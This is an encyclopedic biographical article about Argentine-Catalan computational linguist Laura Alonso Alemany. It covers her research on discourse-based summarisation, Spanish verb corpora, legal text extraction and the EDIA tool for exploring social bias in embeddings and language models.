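# Laura Alonso Alemany: computational linguist at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba

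## Training in Barcelona and the post in Córdoba

Laura Alonso Alemany, who also publishes under the Catalan form Laura Alonso i Alemany, is a computational linguist from Barcelona. She teaches at FaMAF, the faculty of mathematics, astronomy, physics and computing at the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba in Argentina. She has researched discourse structure, Spanish verbs, legal documents and, more recently, social bias in language models. She works on bias with her FaMAF colleague Luciana Benotti and with Fundación Vía Libre, an Argentine non-profit foundation, and this work is the main reason people outside her field are interested in her. Checking a language model for bias usually requires programming, but most people who know discrimination at first hand, or from years of legal or social work, do not program. According to her profile in the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, she gives people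 methods to influence data-based systems and to "expose them if necessary".

### From dictionaries to learned representations

Computational linguistics is the study of language using computer programs, and the building of programs that do something useful with language, such as translating or summarising it. The engineering side is usually called natural language processing, or NLP. Researchers work from a corpus, a collection of texts used to study a language or to train a program. For many purposes, people must first add annotation to the corpus, which means labels that mark, for instance, the subject of each verb or each clause that gives a reason. A program can learn from the labels, and researchers can test it against them. Annotation is slow and expensive, and much less of it exists for Spanish than for English.

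In the projects where Alonso Alemany started out, programs relied largely on dictionaries written by linguists for information about words. An entry might give a word's part of speech, its senses or its role in an argument. Anyone can read such an entry and disagree with it, but the program has no information beyond what the linguists included.

A word embedding replaces the entry with a list of numbers, often a few hundred long. A program computes the numbers from a corpus, so that words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Judge" ends up close to "magistrate" even though no linguist linked the two. However, a reader can't interpret the numbers, and they reflect whatever associations the corpus contains, including unpleasant ones. An ordinary embedding also gives each word only one list, so "bank" has the same numbers whether it means the side of a river or a lender.

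A masked language model is trained on a very large number of sentences to guess hidden words from the rest of the sentence. It can then score how likely any word is in a given blank. In "The court ___ the appeal", a well-trained model gives "rejected" a high score and "ate" a very low one.

Her publications span this change. For the lexicon that accompanies her doctoral thesis, she collected and labelled 84 entries herself. In 2022 she published RoBERTuito, a masked language model for Spanish social media, with Juan Manuel Pérez, Damián Furman and Franco Luque. It was trained on more than 500 million tweets, according to the abstract on her author page in the ACL Anthology, *Laura Alonso Alemany*. Her more recent work still makes some use of linguistic description. In 2025 she, Juan Cruz Oviedo, Elisabet Comelles Pujadas and Jordi Atserias Batalla entered a competition to rewrite English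 texts for learners at a set level. They gave a small Llama model linguistic descriptions of that level, along with sample rewrites and multi-step instructions, and finished as the sixth-best team. Their best run chose by vote among ten texts from ten different prompts, so the ranking alone doesn't show how much the descriptions helped.

### The degrees and the thesis

She received her first degree, in general linguistics, from the Universitat de Barcelona in 1999. Alonso i Alemany's *Curriculum Vitae* also lists two early jobs, a research scholarship on a computerised database of Spanish and the coordination of lexicographic projects at CLiC, a spin-off of the university. In 2001 she completed a master's thesis on using discourse markers to summarise texts, within an inter-university doctoral programme in cognitive science and language. She completed her doctorate in Barcelona's linguistics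 department in 2005 with the thesis *Representing Discourse for Automatic text Summarization via Shallow NLP Techniques*. Her supervisors were Irene Castellón, from the same department, and Lluís Padró, from the software department of the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya.

The simplest way for a program to summarise a text is to keep some pieces word for word and discard the rest. But the program may keep the wrong pieces, or the pieces it keeps may not make sense together, as when a summary opens with "For this reason" but leaves out the reason. In *PhD research*, a short account of the thesis, Alonso i Alemany describes the goal as a partial representation of discourse that a program can obtain from cues on the surface of the text and that is good enough to judge both relevance and coherence.

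She concentrated on discourse markers, which are words or phrases such as "because", "however" or "for example" that signal how one stretch of text relates to another. The word "shallow" in the title means that the program does little analysis of meaning. Orăşan (2007) explains in *The Role of Linguistic Information for Shallow Language Processing* that shallow methods are easier to implement because they do without elaborate representations of the text and without reasoning over them. A shallow system looks up "because" in a list and acts on the labels there, without trying to work out what a news story claims about the world, as a deep system would.

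The list took several rounds to settle. Alonso (2002), in *Lexicón computacional de marcadores del discurso*, written with Castellón and Padró, describes a first version that the three of them analysed, tried out inside a summariser and then reorganised. The version that goes with the thesis, *parallel in Catalan, Spanish and English*, gives most markers two labels for meaning. The structural label is "elaboration" when the marker introduces a segment that fills in something already under discussion, and "continuation" when the segment moves the text forward. The semantic label is cause, revision (the segment corrects or goes against something), equality (it restates, lists or exemplifies) or context (times, conditions, circumstances). Four common markers and their Spanish counterparts fit together like this:

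| | Cause | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | because (*porque*) | although (*aunque*) |
| Continuation | so (*por tanto*) | however (*no obstante*) |

Given the sentence "The council closed the bridge because the flood had cracked a pillar; however, ambulances may still cross," the program first cuts it at the markers and punctuation into three segments, about the closure, the cracked pillar and the ambulances. It then looks up the markers. "Because" has the labels elaboration and cause, so the pillar segment only supports the closure segment, and a summary can omit it. "However" has the labels continuation and revision, so the ambulance segment belongs to the main line and also corrects what a reader would otherwise conclude. The program keeps that segment and produces "The council closed the bridge; however, ambulances may still cross."

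If the writer had instead written "Although ambulances may still cross, the council closed the bridge," the facts would be the same, but "although" would mark the clause about ambulances as an elaboration, and this time that clause could be cut. The choice of marker shows which fact the writer treated as the main one, and a program can detect this without any information about bridges.

Discourse linguists call the segment that carries the main point the nucleus and the segment that depends on it the satellite. Grammar alone is a poor guide to which is which. In "The minister said that taxes will rise", the news is in the subordinate clause. Discourse markers can also be hard to interpret. Catalan *perquè* can mean "because" or "so that", so it could belong in either row of the table. English "in fact" mostly supports a statement, while Spanish *en realidad* mostly corrects one. When "on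 the other hand" appears without "on the one hand", it is hard to tell how much text it covers, and the notes in *parallel in Catalan, Spanish and English* suggest that human judges would probably struggle too. "In sum" needed its own rule because it introduces a repetition, which the general rule treats as dispensable, but a ready-made summary is what a summariser needs to find.

In *Integrating cohesion and coherence for Automatic Summarization*, Alonso i Alemany and Fuentes Fort tested in 2003 how much information from the markers helped in summarising Spanish news agency stories. They began with a summariser that follows chains of related words through a text (a repeated noun, a name, a near-synonym) and extracts the paragraphs that the largest number of strong chains pass through. They then added information from the markers in stages. They compared the results with human judgements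 of 111 stories, for which at least five judges per story had ranked every paragraph by relevance. Precision is the share of the program's paragraphs that also appear in the judges' summary, recall is the share of the judges' summary that the program found, and cosine measures how similar the two texts are overall.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word chains, including proper names | .73 | .74 | .81 |
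| The same, after deleting satellites | .74 | .75 | .70 |
| The same, with satellites kept but ranked lower | .74 | .76 | .82 |
| The same, plus each segment's role in the argument | .79 | .80 | .84 |
| First paragraph of the story | .95 | .85 | .90 |

Using discourse markers raised precision and recall by about six points. Most of the gain came from tracing the line of argument, and very little from spotting satellites. Using just the first paragraph as the summary scored higher than any of these methods. News writers put the main facts at the top, so position is nearly all a summariser needs in this genre. Alonso i Alemany and Fuentes Fort argued that word chains and discourse markers are basic mechanisms of language and should therefore work in any genre. They may well be right, but they could not test this on a corpus made up entirely of news, and they knew of no other Spanish corpus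 for evaluating summaries. The scoring also put the method at a disadvantage because the judges had ranked whole paragraphs. The program therefore got no credit for cutting a satellite out of the middle of a sentence, although such cuts shortened the summaries from 18.8% to 14.4% of the original length.

The approach was more likely to work on e-mail, which has no fixed place for the main point. With Castellón, Padró, Bernardino Casas and Salvador Climent, she developed CARPANTA, an e-mail summariser that used a parser built on the markers.

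Summarisation has since moved to neural networks that learn the whole step from text to summary from examples. As late as 2021, the doctoral thesis *Semantically-oriented text planning for automatic summarization* still recommended separate stages of analysis, planning and writing where such a network was impractical to train, for instance when the summary has to answer a particular query. Chatbots now write such summaries on request, so the recommendation is out of date. The old lexicon's readable format has lasted better. Alonso i Alemany put the lexicon online and invited visitors to "check, use and criticize" it, which they could do because it was a list of words with labels in plain language. Her much later work on bias also uses lists of words that outsiders can read and argue over.

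### Montevideo and Córdoba

Her CV dates the post at FaMAF from 2005, the year of her doctorate. It also records a postdoctoral grant for 2006–2008 from the Catalan research agency AGAUR, which she held in the natural language processing group of the Universidad de la República in Montevideo, Uruguay. The dates overlap, and Alonso i Alemany lists both a course on discourse in Montevideo in 2006 and courses in Córdoba in every year of the grant. The Montevideo project was still about discourse markers, but it aimed to characterise them from data, a first step away from the hand-made list. She also kept up her Catalan connections. An older personal page lists her as a member of both the language processing group in Córdoba and Grial, the research group "back in Catalunya" where she took her doctorate.

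Argentine universities rank their professors as *adjunto*, *asociado* and *titular*, in ascending order. The CV, whose latest entries are from 2021, lists her as a full-time *profesora adjunta*. According to the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba's *Resolución H. Consejo Directivo* (2025), on 24 February 2025 the faculty's council accepted a competition jury's verdict and asked the university's Superior Council to appoint her full-time associate professor for the statutory seven years. She was the only candidate and already held the position on an interim basis. Another *Resolución H. Consejo Directivo* (2025), from August, lists her as an associate professor on a committee assessing a colleague's promotion to the same rank.

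The specialist course she taught most regularly, from 2006 to 2019, was text mining, the extraction of information from large collections of text. She also taught operating systems and introductory algorithms in the early years, and programming languages from 2011, an unusual load for someone whose degrees are all in linguistics and cognitive science. In the first semester of 2025 she was in charge of Programming Paradigms, with a staff of six and two student assistants, according to the Universidad Nacional de Córdoba's *Distribución Docente Definitiva primer cuatrimestre 2025* (2025). The course is compulsory for third-year computer science students and runs to 120 hours. Its aims, listed in FaMAF's *Paradigmas de Programación* (2024), include explaining what programs in different languages mean and finding the causes of unexpected behaviour.

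She coordinated the computer science department in 2018–19 and the faculty's diploma in data science and machine learning in 2020. She had taught unsupervised learning in the diploma since 2018. This branch of machine learning looks for patterns in unlabelled data, and word embeddings are one of its products. She has also supervised doctoral students, several of whom co-authored the research into Spanish and legal text.

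Some of her teaching was for people outside computing. Alonso i Alemany offers a manual of Perl, a programming language then popular for handling text, which grew out of a short course for linguists who had never programmed. She writes that she enjoys telling newcomers what language processing can and cannot be. At that stage she brought non-programmers in by teaching them some programming. The bias tool she later built with Benotti and Vía Libre doesn't require users to program.

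Alonso i Alemany also worked in industry while at the university. She advised two companies, Inxight in 2004 and Nuance in 2007, on software that analyses Catalan, and in 2013 and 2014 she taught and consulted on data mining for Argentine firms. Her longest engagement was at Machinalis, where she was technical leader for natural language processing from 2010 to 2016. The projects there covered statistical machine translation, question answering and information extraction, which turns text into structured facts such as names, dates and the relations between them. From 2014 she also worked on information extraction from legal texts at the university.

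## Research on Spanish with few labelled examples

The language processing group at FaMAF began in 2005 with two researchers who had just finished their doctorates, Alonso Alemany in Barcelona and Gabriel Infante-Lopez in Amsterdam. Argentina had very few specialists in the field, and they worked in isolation, so the two focused mainly on teaching in the first years. By 2010 the group had five faculty researchers, including Luciana Benotti, and four doctoral students. *Data-driven computational linguistics at FaMAF-UNC, Argentina* (Alonso i Alemany and Infante-Lopez, 2010) describes the group's aim as developing language technology for "our languages" that performs about as well as the best technology for English.

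The main obstacle was the shortage of labelled text. Infante-Lopez's side of the group tried to get around it with a well-known method that learns from unlabelled text, inferring sentence structure from parts of speech alone. The method worked well for English but far worse for Spanish, probably because Spanish word order is freer. For example, *el tren llegó* and *llegó el tren* are both normal ways to say that the train arrived.

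Alonso Alemany worked on text mining and on describing language from data. With Santiago Bruno, whose degree thesis she supervised, she looked for better ways to train a program to identify relations between entities in biomedical articles from a small labelled corpus. They tried adding the program's own predictions to its training examples. They also tried merging narrow types of relation into broader ones, first with automatic clustering and then with an existing ontology, an organised inventory of the concepts in a subject. Only the ontology gave good results. She returned to ontologies some years later, with legal texts.

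### Spanish verbs

Much of the group's work on Spanish concerned which complements a verb takes. *Poner* ("put") needs a thing and a place, while *dormir* ("sleep") needs neither. A parser with this information can determine that *en la mesa* ("on the table") in *puso el libro en la mesa* describes where someone put the book, not which book it was.

Alonso Alemany built SenSem, a hand-labelled corpus, with colleagues at three Catalan universities. It has 100 sentences for each of the 250 most frequent Spanish verbs, all from the newspaper *El Periódico de Catalunya*. The annotators labelled the sense of the verb, the grammatical function and role of each phrase that depends on it, and some aspects of the whole sentence's meaning, such as whether it is reflexive or impersonal.

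Even 25,000 sentences left many verb senses without examples. In *SenSem*, Vàzquez, Alonso and colleagues report that 34% of the about 1,140 verb senses on their list had no example, and another 7.5% had exactly one. Some of the missing senses are everyday ones that newspapers seldom use, such as *alcanzar* meaning to be able to touch something. The labels in 17% of the sentences contained at least one mistake, and the team wrote routines to catch the mechanical ones, such as a prepositional phrase that doesn't start with a preposition.

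Spanish has thousands of verbs, so labelling them all this way was unrealistic. IRASubcat, which Romina Altamirano developed in a 2009 degree thesis supervised by Alonso Alemany, collects the patterns automatically. It needs only a corpus with the verbs marked, though it can also use richer labels.

Suppose a corpus has six sentences with *cortar* ("cut"). Three have only a subject and a direct object (Ana cut the bread), two add a "with" phrase (with a knife), and one adds a "for" phrase (for the children). IRASubcat orders the parts by frequency and arranges the patterns as a tree, with the subject at the root, then the object, then "with" and "for" at the tips. Parts that appear almost only at the tips, and much less often than the part before them, are probably optional. The program prunes and records them, then rebuilds the tree, repeating this until there are no more such parts to prune.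 For *cortar*, a subject and a direct object remain.

In *IRASubcat, a highly customizable, language independent tool*, Altamirano and Alonso i Alemany (2010) compared the tool's results for the 20 most frequent verb senses in SenSem with the patterns that linguists had assigned by hand. With a simple frequency cut-off, precision was .79 and recall .70, giving a combined score (F-measure) of .74. They also tried a statistical test of whether a verb and a pattern occur together more often than chance would explain, but the F-measure fell to .39 at the most lenient setting and .14 at the strictest. A plausible reason is that the most ordinary pattern, subject plus object, occurs with so many verbs that it is not strongly associated with any of them.

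The .74 score depends on SenSem's hand-made labels, which most languages lack. Altamirano and Alonso i Alemany tried a harder case by running the tool on Russian text with automatic part-of-speech labels and inspecting the verbs for "sleep", "eat" and "give". The strongest patterns looked right, but three verbs are too few for a score. Tolone and Altamirano (2013), in *Adding frequencies to the LGLex lexicon with IRASUBCAT*, later used the tool on the output of a French parser to add frequencies to a dictionary of verbs.

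### Choosing which examples to label

When people can label only a few hundred sentences, it matters which ones they label, and in active learning a program helps them choose. The program trains on a small labelled set, scores the unlabelled examples and selects some for a person to label. It then retrains on the larger set, and the cycle repeats.

Alonso Alemany tried active learning with Cristian Cardellino and two researchers in France, Serena Villata and Elena Cabrio, on English-language licences for software and data. The program had to find the sentences that state a permission, a prohibition or a duty, so that a computer could check what a user may do. Suppose that after training on twenty labelled sentences, it gives a high probability that "You may copy this work" is a permission, but similar probabilities to different categories for "Copies must not omit this notice". The usual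 strategy, uncertainty sampling, sends the second sentence to a person to label, because that label should improve the program more.

This strategy did badly on the licences, sometimes worse than picking sentences at random. Cardellino, Villata and colleagues (2015), in *Information Extraction with Active Learning*, clearly improved on random choice by doing the opposite and labelling the sentences the program was most certain about. Their explanation is that a program with very few examples can be wrong even when it is highly certain. Having a person check its most certain guesses either strengthens the core of each category or corrects a basic mistake early. Doubtful cases become useful later, when only the borders between categories need work.

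The explanation is sensible, but the experiment simulated the labelling with only 156 examples, 20 of them in the starting set. Cardellino, Teruel and Alonso i Alemany (2015) repeated the comparison in *Reversing uncertainty sampling to improve active learning schemes*, using samples of 1,000 posts from a standard collection of online discussions. Over the whole learning process, neither strategy differed significantly from random choice. With categories of equal size, starting from the certain cases did slightly better early on, as the explanation predicts. With three small categories and one large catch-all, which is much closer to the licence data, it did worse early on and better later. The licence result may therefore not apply to other texts.

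The same three researchers also combined the two ideas in *Combining semi-supervised and active learning to recognize minority senses* (2015). To recognise rare word senses, they enlarged a labelled corpus with examples that the program labelled itself with high confidence and with borderline examples chosen by active learning. Mamooler, Lebret and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Active Learning Pipeline for Legal Text Classification* that most active learning strategies need labelled samples before they can begin, and in law those samples are expensive.

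Cardellino and Milagro Teruel were Alonso Alemany's doctoral students. She lists Cardellino's 2018 thesis on information extraction and Teruel's 2019 thesis on machine learning for language, which she co-supervised with Marcelo Errecalde of the Universidad Nacional de San Luis. Cardellino also made a Spanish word embedding that the group later used in its bias tool.

### Wikipedia as a source of legal labels

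In 2017 Cardellino, Teruel, Alonso Alemany and Villata tried to avoid all hand-labelling in building a program that finds and categorises the people, institutions, laws and other entities in legal documents. Wikipedia already has something close to labels, because its editors link names to articles. If the words "Treaty of Rome" link to the article on that treaty, and an ontology of Wikipedia topics lists the article under treaties, a program can treat the phrase as a labelled example of a treaty.

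The researchers matched the categories of LKIF, an ontology of legal concepts, to those of YAGO, an ontology built from Wikipedia. They found a counterpart for 30 of the 69 legal categories. The rest were too abstract or had no law-specific equivalent in YAGO. The matches gave them 4.5 million labelled mentions with almost no effort, although many were of a few common entities and some categories still had few examples.

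To cope with categories that had few examples, the researchers used curriculum learning, in which training examples are presented in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. For "Treaty of Rome", a small neural network first learns that the phrase names an entity, then that the entity is a document, then that it is a treaty, and finally which narrow YAGO category it belongs to. At each step the researchers replaced only the network's final layer and kept what it had learned so far. They also tried the reverse order, from narrow categories to broad ones.

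In *Legal NERC with ontologies, Wikipedia and curriculum learning*, Cardellino, Teruel and colleagues (2017) tested the network on Wikipedia text held out from training and on excerpts from five judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, in which four people had labelled about 1,500 entities. The scores are F-measures averaged over the categories, excluding words that belong to no entity. In ordinary training, the network learns each level separately, with no planned order.

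| Task | Wikipedia, ordinary training | Wikipedia, broad to narrow | Wikipedia, narrow to broad | Court judgments, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity or not | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | .43 |
| 6 broad categories | .85 | .85 | .87 | .25 |
| 21 legal categories | .68 | .66 | .65 | .17 |
| 122 narrow categories | .69 | .68 | (starting point) | .08 |

Training from narrow to broad gave the best result for the six broad categories, by two points. For the 21 legal categories, ordinary training was better than either curriculum. Cardellino and colleagues concluded that the legal categories fitted badly between the other two levels. The scores support this, since the network did slightly better with the 122 Wikipedia categories than with the 21 legal ones. In a companion paper, *Learning Slowly To Learn Better* (2017), the same team used somewhat different levels and a different average,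 and the broad-to-narrow order did very slightly better than ordinary training. The two papers suggest that the order made little difference.

The program performed much worse on court judgments than on Wikipedia. The team proposed using it for a first pass that human annotators would then correct, which was reasonable because its labels were free. But with six categories, its average recall on the judgments was .25, so the annotators would still have had to find most of the entities themselves. Two months later, the same four researchers reported a much higher figure in Villata (2017), an F-measure of around 80% for Wikipedia text and a small sample of the court's judgments. The two results are hard to reconcile, but the earlier paper has the advantage of giving a separate score for the judgments at every level.

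### When the annotators disagree

Scores like these are reliable only if the human labels are right. If two careful people label the same text differently, a program can't match both, and it may be learning a distinction that nobody can draw consistently. The SenSem team had already found such disagreements when its first four annotators labelled a shared set of sentences. The annotators disagreed most about which phrases a verb requires and which are optional, and the team used the comparison to write clearer instructions.

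Teruel, Cardellino, Alonso Alemany, Villata and Fernando Cardellino made this into a method in 2018, again with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Say two people sort 100 sentences into "argument" and "not argument". Each puts 50 in each group, and they agree on 80 sentences. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so kappa is (.80 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

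The annotators marked premises, claims that rest on premises, and "major claims" that express the author's general stance. Teruel, Cardellino and colleagues report in *Increasing Argument Annotation Reproducibility by Using Inter-annotator Agreement to Improve Guidelines* that agreement (kappa) was .77 to .84 on whether a sentence contained any part of an argument, but only .48 to .56 on which part it was. Agreement was lowest on major claims, where one pair of annotators had none in common.

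The team therefore merged major claims into the claims category. Kappa rose from .48 to .51 for one pair of annotators and from .56 to .64 for the other. Some gain was almost certain, because merging two categories that people confuse removes those disagreements from the count, so the rise doesn't mean that the annotators understood the texts any better.

The team also changed the guidelines after looking at how courts argue. Annotators had been labelling a court's declaration that a state has violated a right sometimes as a claim and sometimes as a premise. The new guidelines tell them to label it as a claim in the judgment that makes it, where the court must give reasons for it, and as a premise in any later judgment that cites it as settled law to support something else. This seems more useful than the merger, since it settles a real ambiguity and keeps the distinction, but the team was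 still labelling documents under the new guidelines and had no agreement figures for them yet.

Teruel and colleagues also trained a program on part of the corpus and found that it did worse where people disagreed more. It never recognised a major claim, but the corpus contained few of them, so a shortage of examples may explain this as well as the vague definition does. Some of the program's apparent errors in the 2017 results on court judgments may also have been matters of opinion. Kappa for the entities there was only .40 to .61, mostly because people disagreed about what counted as an entity.

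Damián Furman studied what can be labelled reliably in social media texts. Furman had been working since 2019 on a doctorate at the Universidad de Buenos Aires about finding arguments in such texts, co-supervised by Alonso Alemany and Vanina Martínez. In 2023 the three of them, with Pablo Torres, José Rodríguez and Diego Letzen, adapted the Periodic Table of Arguments, a classification by the argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans, to hate speech. The classification depends partly on whether each statement in an argument asserts a fact, a value or a policy. For example, a tweet alleging that migrants commit crimes and demanding their expulsion uses a supposed fact to support a policy. The team tested separately how reliably a program could identify each aspect of the classification. They then worked out how to adapt the scheme for the aspects that the program could not identify, according to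 the abstract on Alonso Alemany's ACL Anthology page.

### From tweets to prompts

RoBERTuito, the 2022 model for Spanish social media, takes a different approach to the shortage of labels. Its developers did most of the training on raw tweets by having the model guess hidden words, which requires no annotation. Researchers then train it a little further on a much smaller labelled set for a particular task, such as detecting hateful messages. According to *Laura Alonso Alemany*, it beat other Spanish models on a set of tasks with text written by users and was among the best on tests with messages that mix English and Spanish. Its developers released both the model and the tweets.

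Large general-purpose models that follow written instructions have since replaced adapted versions of models like RoBERTuito for many tasks. A few examples in the prompt can now partly substitute for a labelled training set. Her group's 2025 entry in the text-simplification competition worked this way, though in English. The team prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, without training it further. They came sixth among the teams, and their best run was 13th in the overall ranking.

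## EDIA, a tool for exploring bias without programming

EDIA began in 2021 as one of the first papers the A+ Alliance funded in a programme for feminist research on AI. Alonso Alemany led the project with her colleague Luciana Benotti, a computer scientist also affiliated with CONICET, Argentina's national research council. They partnered with Fundación Vía Libre, a feminist civil society organisation led by Beatriz Busaniche. According to the A+ Alliance, the programme later funded a prototype and then a pilot, with money from Canada's International Development Research Centre, and in 2024 Mozilla's Data Futures Lab chose the project as one of five for an infrastructure award.

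EDIA's name comes from the Spanish for "Stereotypes and Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence". The first paper, *A tool to overcome technical barriers for bias assessment* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, July 2022), was largely a plan. It reported two trials with an existing Python library called Responsibly and set out a seven-month timetable for building something easier to use. By the preprint's third version, in March 2023, the team had built the tool, grown from seven authors to thirteen, and changed the title to one beginning *A methodology to characterize bias and harmful stereotypes*. Nine of them gave a shorter account, *Bias assessment for experts in discrimination, not in computer science* (Alonso Alemany, Benotti and colleagues, 2023), at a workshop in May 2023.

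The team defines bias as systematic errors that affect some groups of people more than others, and by more than chance would explain. A program that misfiles 4% of all applications at random is inaccurate, but it would also be biased if it misfiled 12% of immigrants' applications and 2% of most other people's. EDIA shows associations inside an embedding or language model that might cause such errors, but it doesn't count the errors themselves, so a user who finds a worrying association still has to check whether it harms anyone in practice.

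Other tools could already do much of this. At least one Python library handled several languages, although UTEC (2023), a Uruguayan technical university that hosted a talk on EDIA, wrote that no such tool had existed for Spanish. EDIA's main advantage is that it requires no code. The team compared four tools with a graphical interface, and EDIA was the only one that covered both word embeddings and language models without requiring knowledge of language processing. Where possible, its screens refer to words, contexts and similarity instead of using terms like "vector" and "cosine".

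### Looking at the training text

In an early trial, a group of social scientists, journalists and linguists placed verbs on a scale from "young" to "old". "Sleep" came out closer to "old", and they wanted to read the sentences this result came from before drawing any conclusion. The library couldn't show those sentences, and one participant told the team, "I feel like I am torturing the data".

EDIA's first function is a response to such requests. The user enters a word and sees how often it appears in the text used to train the embedding, how this compares with the rest of the vocabulary, and how the word is spread across different parts of the corpus. The user can also read passages that contain it. Frequency matters because there is little evidence of how a rare word is used, so it may end up close to another word in the embedding by accident.

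The second function draws a map of the words the user enters, with similar words close together. An embedding has too many dimensions to draw, so EDIA uses principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the two directions in which the words differ most and discards the rest. This distorts some distances, as on a flat map of the Earth. EDIA also suggests similar words from the embedding. These can help the user extend a list, and they sometimes reveal a meaning the user hadn't thought of.

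### Biases in words

For the third function, the user defines a bias space, a scale between two opposed ideas. Each end is a list of words, such as "woman, girl, she, mother, daughter, feminine" and "man, boy, he, father, son, masculine". The user then enters words of interest, perhaps occupations, and EDIA shows which end each word is closer to and by how much.

Closeness here means cosine similarity. For two words with number lists *a* and *b*:

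cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top half is the first number of *a* times the first number of *b*, plus the second times the second, and so on. The bottom half is the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Here is an invented example with two numbers per word instead of hundreds. Suppose the feminine words average (0, 2), the masculine words average (2, 0), and "nurse" is (3, 4), which has length 5.

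- Similarity of "nurse" to the feminine end: (3 × 0 + 4 × 2) / (5 × 2) = .80
- Similarity of "nurse" to the masculine end: (3 × 2 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 2) = .60

"Nurse" therefore leans towards the feminine end by .20. If "leader" is (12, 5), its similarities are .38 and .92, and it leans towards the masculine end by .54.

If the user adds a few words to the feminine list and its average moves to (1, 2), the similarity of "nurse" to that end rises to .98, and its lean almost doubles to .38. The lean changes because the user has redefined "feminine", while the embedding stays the same. EDIA's own measure, which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, is similar and depends on the lists in the same way.

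Users are therefore meant to work in rounds. They define the ends, look at where the words fall, check anything odd in the training text or on the map, change the lists and look again. Once they think the lists capture the bias they have in mind, they can apply them to another embedding and compare the two. They can also combine two scales, such as feminine to masculine and young to old, in one picture.

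Word lists don't translate well from English to Spanish. The team placed 16 English words and their Spanish translations on the gender scale, and eight were closer to the feminine end in English but only five in Spanish. One word that moved was "nurse", which appeared in the Spanish list as the masculine *enfermero*, so its position partly reflects grammar. The English and Spanish embeddings were also different, so the count can't show which language's texts are more stereotyped.

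Researchers had proposed handling grammatical gender with an extra mathematical dimension. Alonso Alemany and colleagues preferred to choose the words more carefully, because people without technical training can do that. They advised against defining the feminine and masculine ends with pronouns alone, since Spanish speakers often leave pronouns out. For neutral words, they used verbs, abstract and collective nouns, and adjectives ending in *-ble*, which have the same form for both genders. Where a word has two forms, they compared the pair. *Enfermera* was much closer to the feminine end than *enfermero* was to the masculine end, which is better evidence of a stereotype than the position of either form alone.

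### Biases in sentences

The fourth function works with a masked language model. The user writes a sentence with an asterisk for the blank and lists the words to try in it, and EDIA ranks the completed sentences by how likely the model rates them. EDIA's landing page gives the example "Homosexual couples should not be allowed to get married", with "heterosexual" as the alternative.

The obvious method would be to compare how likely the model finds each word in the blank, but that would favour common words. EDIA follows a measure from Nikita Nangia and colleagues (2020) that avoids much of this problem. The measure keeps the inserted word visible, hides each of the other words in turn, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden words:

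score = Σ log P(shared word | the rest of the sentence, including the inserted word)

"Old people forget" and "Young people forget" share the words "people" and "forget". In this example, again with invented numbers, the model gives "people" a probability of .50 and "forget" .04 when the first word is "old". The score is log(.50) + log(.04), or about −3.9. When the first word is "young", "people" still gets .50 but "forget" gets only .01, and the score is about −5.3. The first score is higher, so the model prefers the sentence about old people.

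Alonso Alemany and colleagues write that a model has no bias with respect to the stereotypes in those sentences if it prefers them equally, and some bias otherwise. This is too strict to apply literally, since two sentences will almost never get exactly the same score. A user has to decide how large a gap matters, and should probably try several wordings before concluding that the model has absorbed a stereotype.

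### A fictional investigation

To show how the functions fit together, the team wrote a story based on their experience with data scientists and discrimination experts. They set it in Argentina and then moved it to the United States for English-speaking readers.

Marilina, a data scientist, builds a program that sends citizens' requests to the right government department. It uses a ready-made word embedding to judge how similar each new request is to ones that people have already sorted. The embedding improves overall accuracy, but Marilina, who is descended from Latin American immigrants, notices that the program sometimes sends Latin American immigrants' applications for small business grants to the immigration department. Their requests take longer, some get lost, and some applicants give up. Hairdressers and bakeries are affected more than other businesses.

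She suspects the embedding and opens EDIA. She defines a scale with "Latin American" at one end and "North American" at the other, and finds "hairdresser" and "bakery" closer to the Latin American end, as she expected. But the words at the other end make no sense to her, and she doesn't know what to do next. She calls the non-discrimination office, which sends Tomás, a social worker.

Tomás can't program, and Marilina's first explanation of embeddings, with its sparse and dense spaces, doesn't help him. But he understands that the program represents a word by the contexts it appears in. He starts by reading those contexts and finds that the news stories in the training text mention Latin Americans mainly in connection with disasters, folk customs and a few stereotyped jobs.

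Tomás then replaces Marilina's single terms with longer lists, because the peculiarities of one term can distort the whole scale. From EDIA's suggestions, he adds "latino" and the names of nationalities. He drops "shop" from the words of interest because it is often short for Photoshop, and "capoeira trainer" because it is too rare to have a reliable position. With the new lists, the occupations near the Latin American end match the applications that go astray, such as those from hairdressers, bakers and dressmakers. He can now report a pattern that may predict errors nobody has noticed yet. He suggests finding a different embedding or editing the training text so that these occupations appear with a wider mix of nationalities.

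The story explains well why a social worker might do better than a data scientist with the same tool, but its diagnosis is incomplete. Tomás adjusts his lists until they agree with errors he already knows about, so the agreement can't confirm that the embedding caused them. To test this, Marilina would have to replace the embedding and see whether the grant applications reach the right department, but the story ends before she does.

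### The workshops

The team developed EDIA through workshops held before and after it had a graphical interface. The two early trials used the Python library. In one, data science students near the end of a year-long course applied the method to scales such as rich to poor, concluded that "poor" was closer to negative words, and reported few difficulties. In the other, the social scientists questioned the method throughout and asked for word frequencies, contexts and suggestions of similar words, all of which are now in the tool.

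The two groups were taught differently, so profession alone may not explain this difference. The students had a take-home exercise in applying a method they had just learned, as was usual throughout their course. The social scientists were in a twelve-hour workshop that encouraged criticism, and the team had asked them for feedback. Alonso Alemany and colleagues attributed the students' uncritical approach to the way they themselves had presented the method.

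In the later format, unpaid volunteers answered a survey, spent three hours working with the tool in person, and answered a second survey. They worked on biases in their own fields, including age, body size, disability and aporophobia (hostility towards poor people). Some looked at stereotypes about people from particular Argentine provinces. One group found that the language model associated words for female sexuality with disease and words for male sexuality with health, which a tool that blocked sexual vocabulary would have hidden.

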